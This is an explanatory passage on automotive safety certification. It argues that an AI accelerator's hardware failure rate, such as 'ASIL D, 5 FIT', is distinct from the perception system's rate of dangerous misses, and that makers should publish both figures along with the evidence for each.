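People can mistake an accelerator's rate of dangerous failures for the whole car's. Suppose a car's perception system, even on perfect hardware, dangerously misses a person once per million hours, or at 1,000 FIT. Raising the accelerator's coverage from 96% to 99% lowers the hardware's share from 20 to 5 FIT, but the total falls only from 1,020 to 1,005 FIT. A buyer who takes "ASIL D, 5 FIT" on the accelerator as the car's rate of dangerous failures underestimates that rate by a factor of about 200.

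This objection is about the certificate, not the value of the checks. It is right that a hardware figure is no evidence of good perception. That evidence has to come from work under ISO 21448, where NVIDIA requires perception failures to be "sufficiently rare".

The two risks need separate evidence because good results on one kind of test can't make up for missing or poor results on the other. Engineers calculate the hardware risk from component fault rates and fault injection, and estimate the perception risk from recorded images, simulations and test drives on working hardware.

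The perception figure is also much harder to establish. A company relying on driving alone would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous miss to show, with 95% confidence, that such misses occur at less than 10 FIT. That would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. Simulation can shorten this, but only to the extent that the simulated scenes resemble real traffic. Reporting a precise hardware figure beside a vague perception figure can make the hardware look like the main risk.

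A maker can avoid this by publishing both figures with the evidence for each. Article 15 already requires makers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If they also stated the coverage and reaction time of the execution checks, buyers would know how reliably and how quickly the device detects a hardware fault.
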